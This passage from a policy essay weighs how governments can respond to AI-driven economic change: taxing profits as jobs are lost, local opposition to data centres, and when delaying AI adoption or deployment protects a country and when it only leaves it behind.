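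The loss is much smaller if people find new jobs quickly or growth elsewhere raises revenue. But a government can't count on either happening in time, and new tax laws take years to pass. The government could start moving taxes from wages towards profits, land and consumption now, and publish the changes in benefits that would take effect if unemployment passed a certain level. *Europe 2031* recommends the Danish model, in which firms can dismiss staff easily and workers get generous support and retraining. Kaltheuner objects that *Europe 2031* proposes loosening protection for workers without explaining how the state would tax the new profits.

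Opposition is already affecting AI policy in the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by April 2026 AI safety groups were recruiting video makers to spread their warnings, and that surveys showed most Americans supported government rules for AI. Someone can want rules for AI companies and still accept a new factory or power line, but local opponents have blocked or delayed many American data centres.

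A serious accident could turn that unease into a ban, as Three Mile Island nearly did for nuclear power. Leicht concludes that people who want a fast takeoff should care about preventing disasters as much as people who fear it. Officials can test public consent before they need it by checking whether towns volunteer for projects after seeing the compensation in writing, and whether opposition parties would keep the policy after an election. If support depends on one party, a company planning a ten-year investment must assume the rules may change halfway through.

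### When waiting helps

Many people see advantages in going slowly. In her response to *Europe 2031*, Sarah Weiler asks whether building more data centres would make AI advance faster than society can adapt and researchers can make it safe. In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Caudron wants Europe to stop chasing the most powerful models and focus on using the ones that are useful.

How far a country falls behind by starting late depends on how growth behaves. If two identical countries grow 10% a year and one starts a year late, it stays 9% behind. In Davidson's formula, where growth accelerates, a country that starts a year late with the same initial growth rate has half the leader's output in the leader's ninth year. Copying the leader's technology would narrow both gaps. A year's delay therefore matters little in an ordinary economy but could leave a country far behind in an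 accelerating one, unless the technology spreads easily.

Waiting is most useful when the country that waits is the one that would suffer the harm. A benefits office that delays automatic refusals for two years protects its own claimants and can study other countries' mistakes in the meantime. The same is true of a regulator that keeps humanoid robots behind fences until it has tested them near people. But an office that waits without testing will later get a more powerful system with no more experience of running one, which is how people end up unprepared for a pent-up takeoff.

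Waiting does much less to reduce dangers that cross borders. If Europe refuses a data centre, the chips will probably go to Virginia or the Gulf, because chip factories already make nearly as many as they can. Europe 2031 uses this reasoning to argue that building in Europe would hardly change the world's total compute. By the same reasoning, refusing to build would hardly slow AI down. That would change if power became scarcer than chips, since the refused chips might then sit unused. Binder argued in his interview with Moorhouse that competition makes choosing low growth unstable.

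A delay to the most dangerous research works only if it covers the few companies able to do that research. A compulsory wait before using a much stronger model would cover them. In June, the US government delayed two models from one company while officials examined a specific security concern. The delay gave officials time for the checks, but it also took the models away from people using them to defend computer networks. A government that orders such a pause could exempt vetted defenders in allied countries from the first day, but only if it has listed them before the emergency starts.
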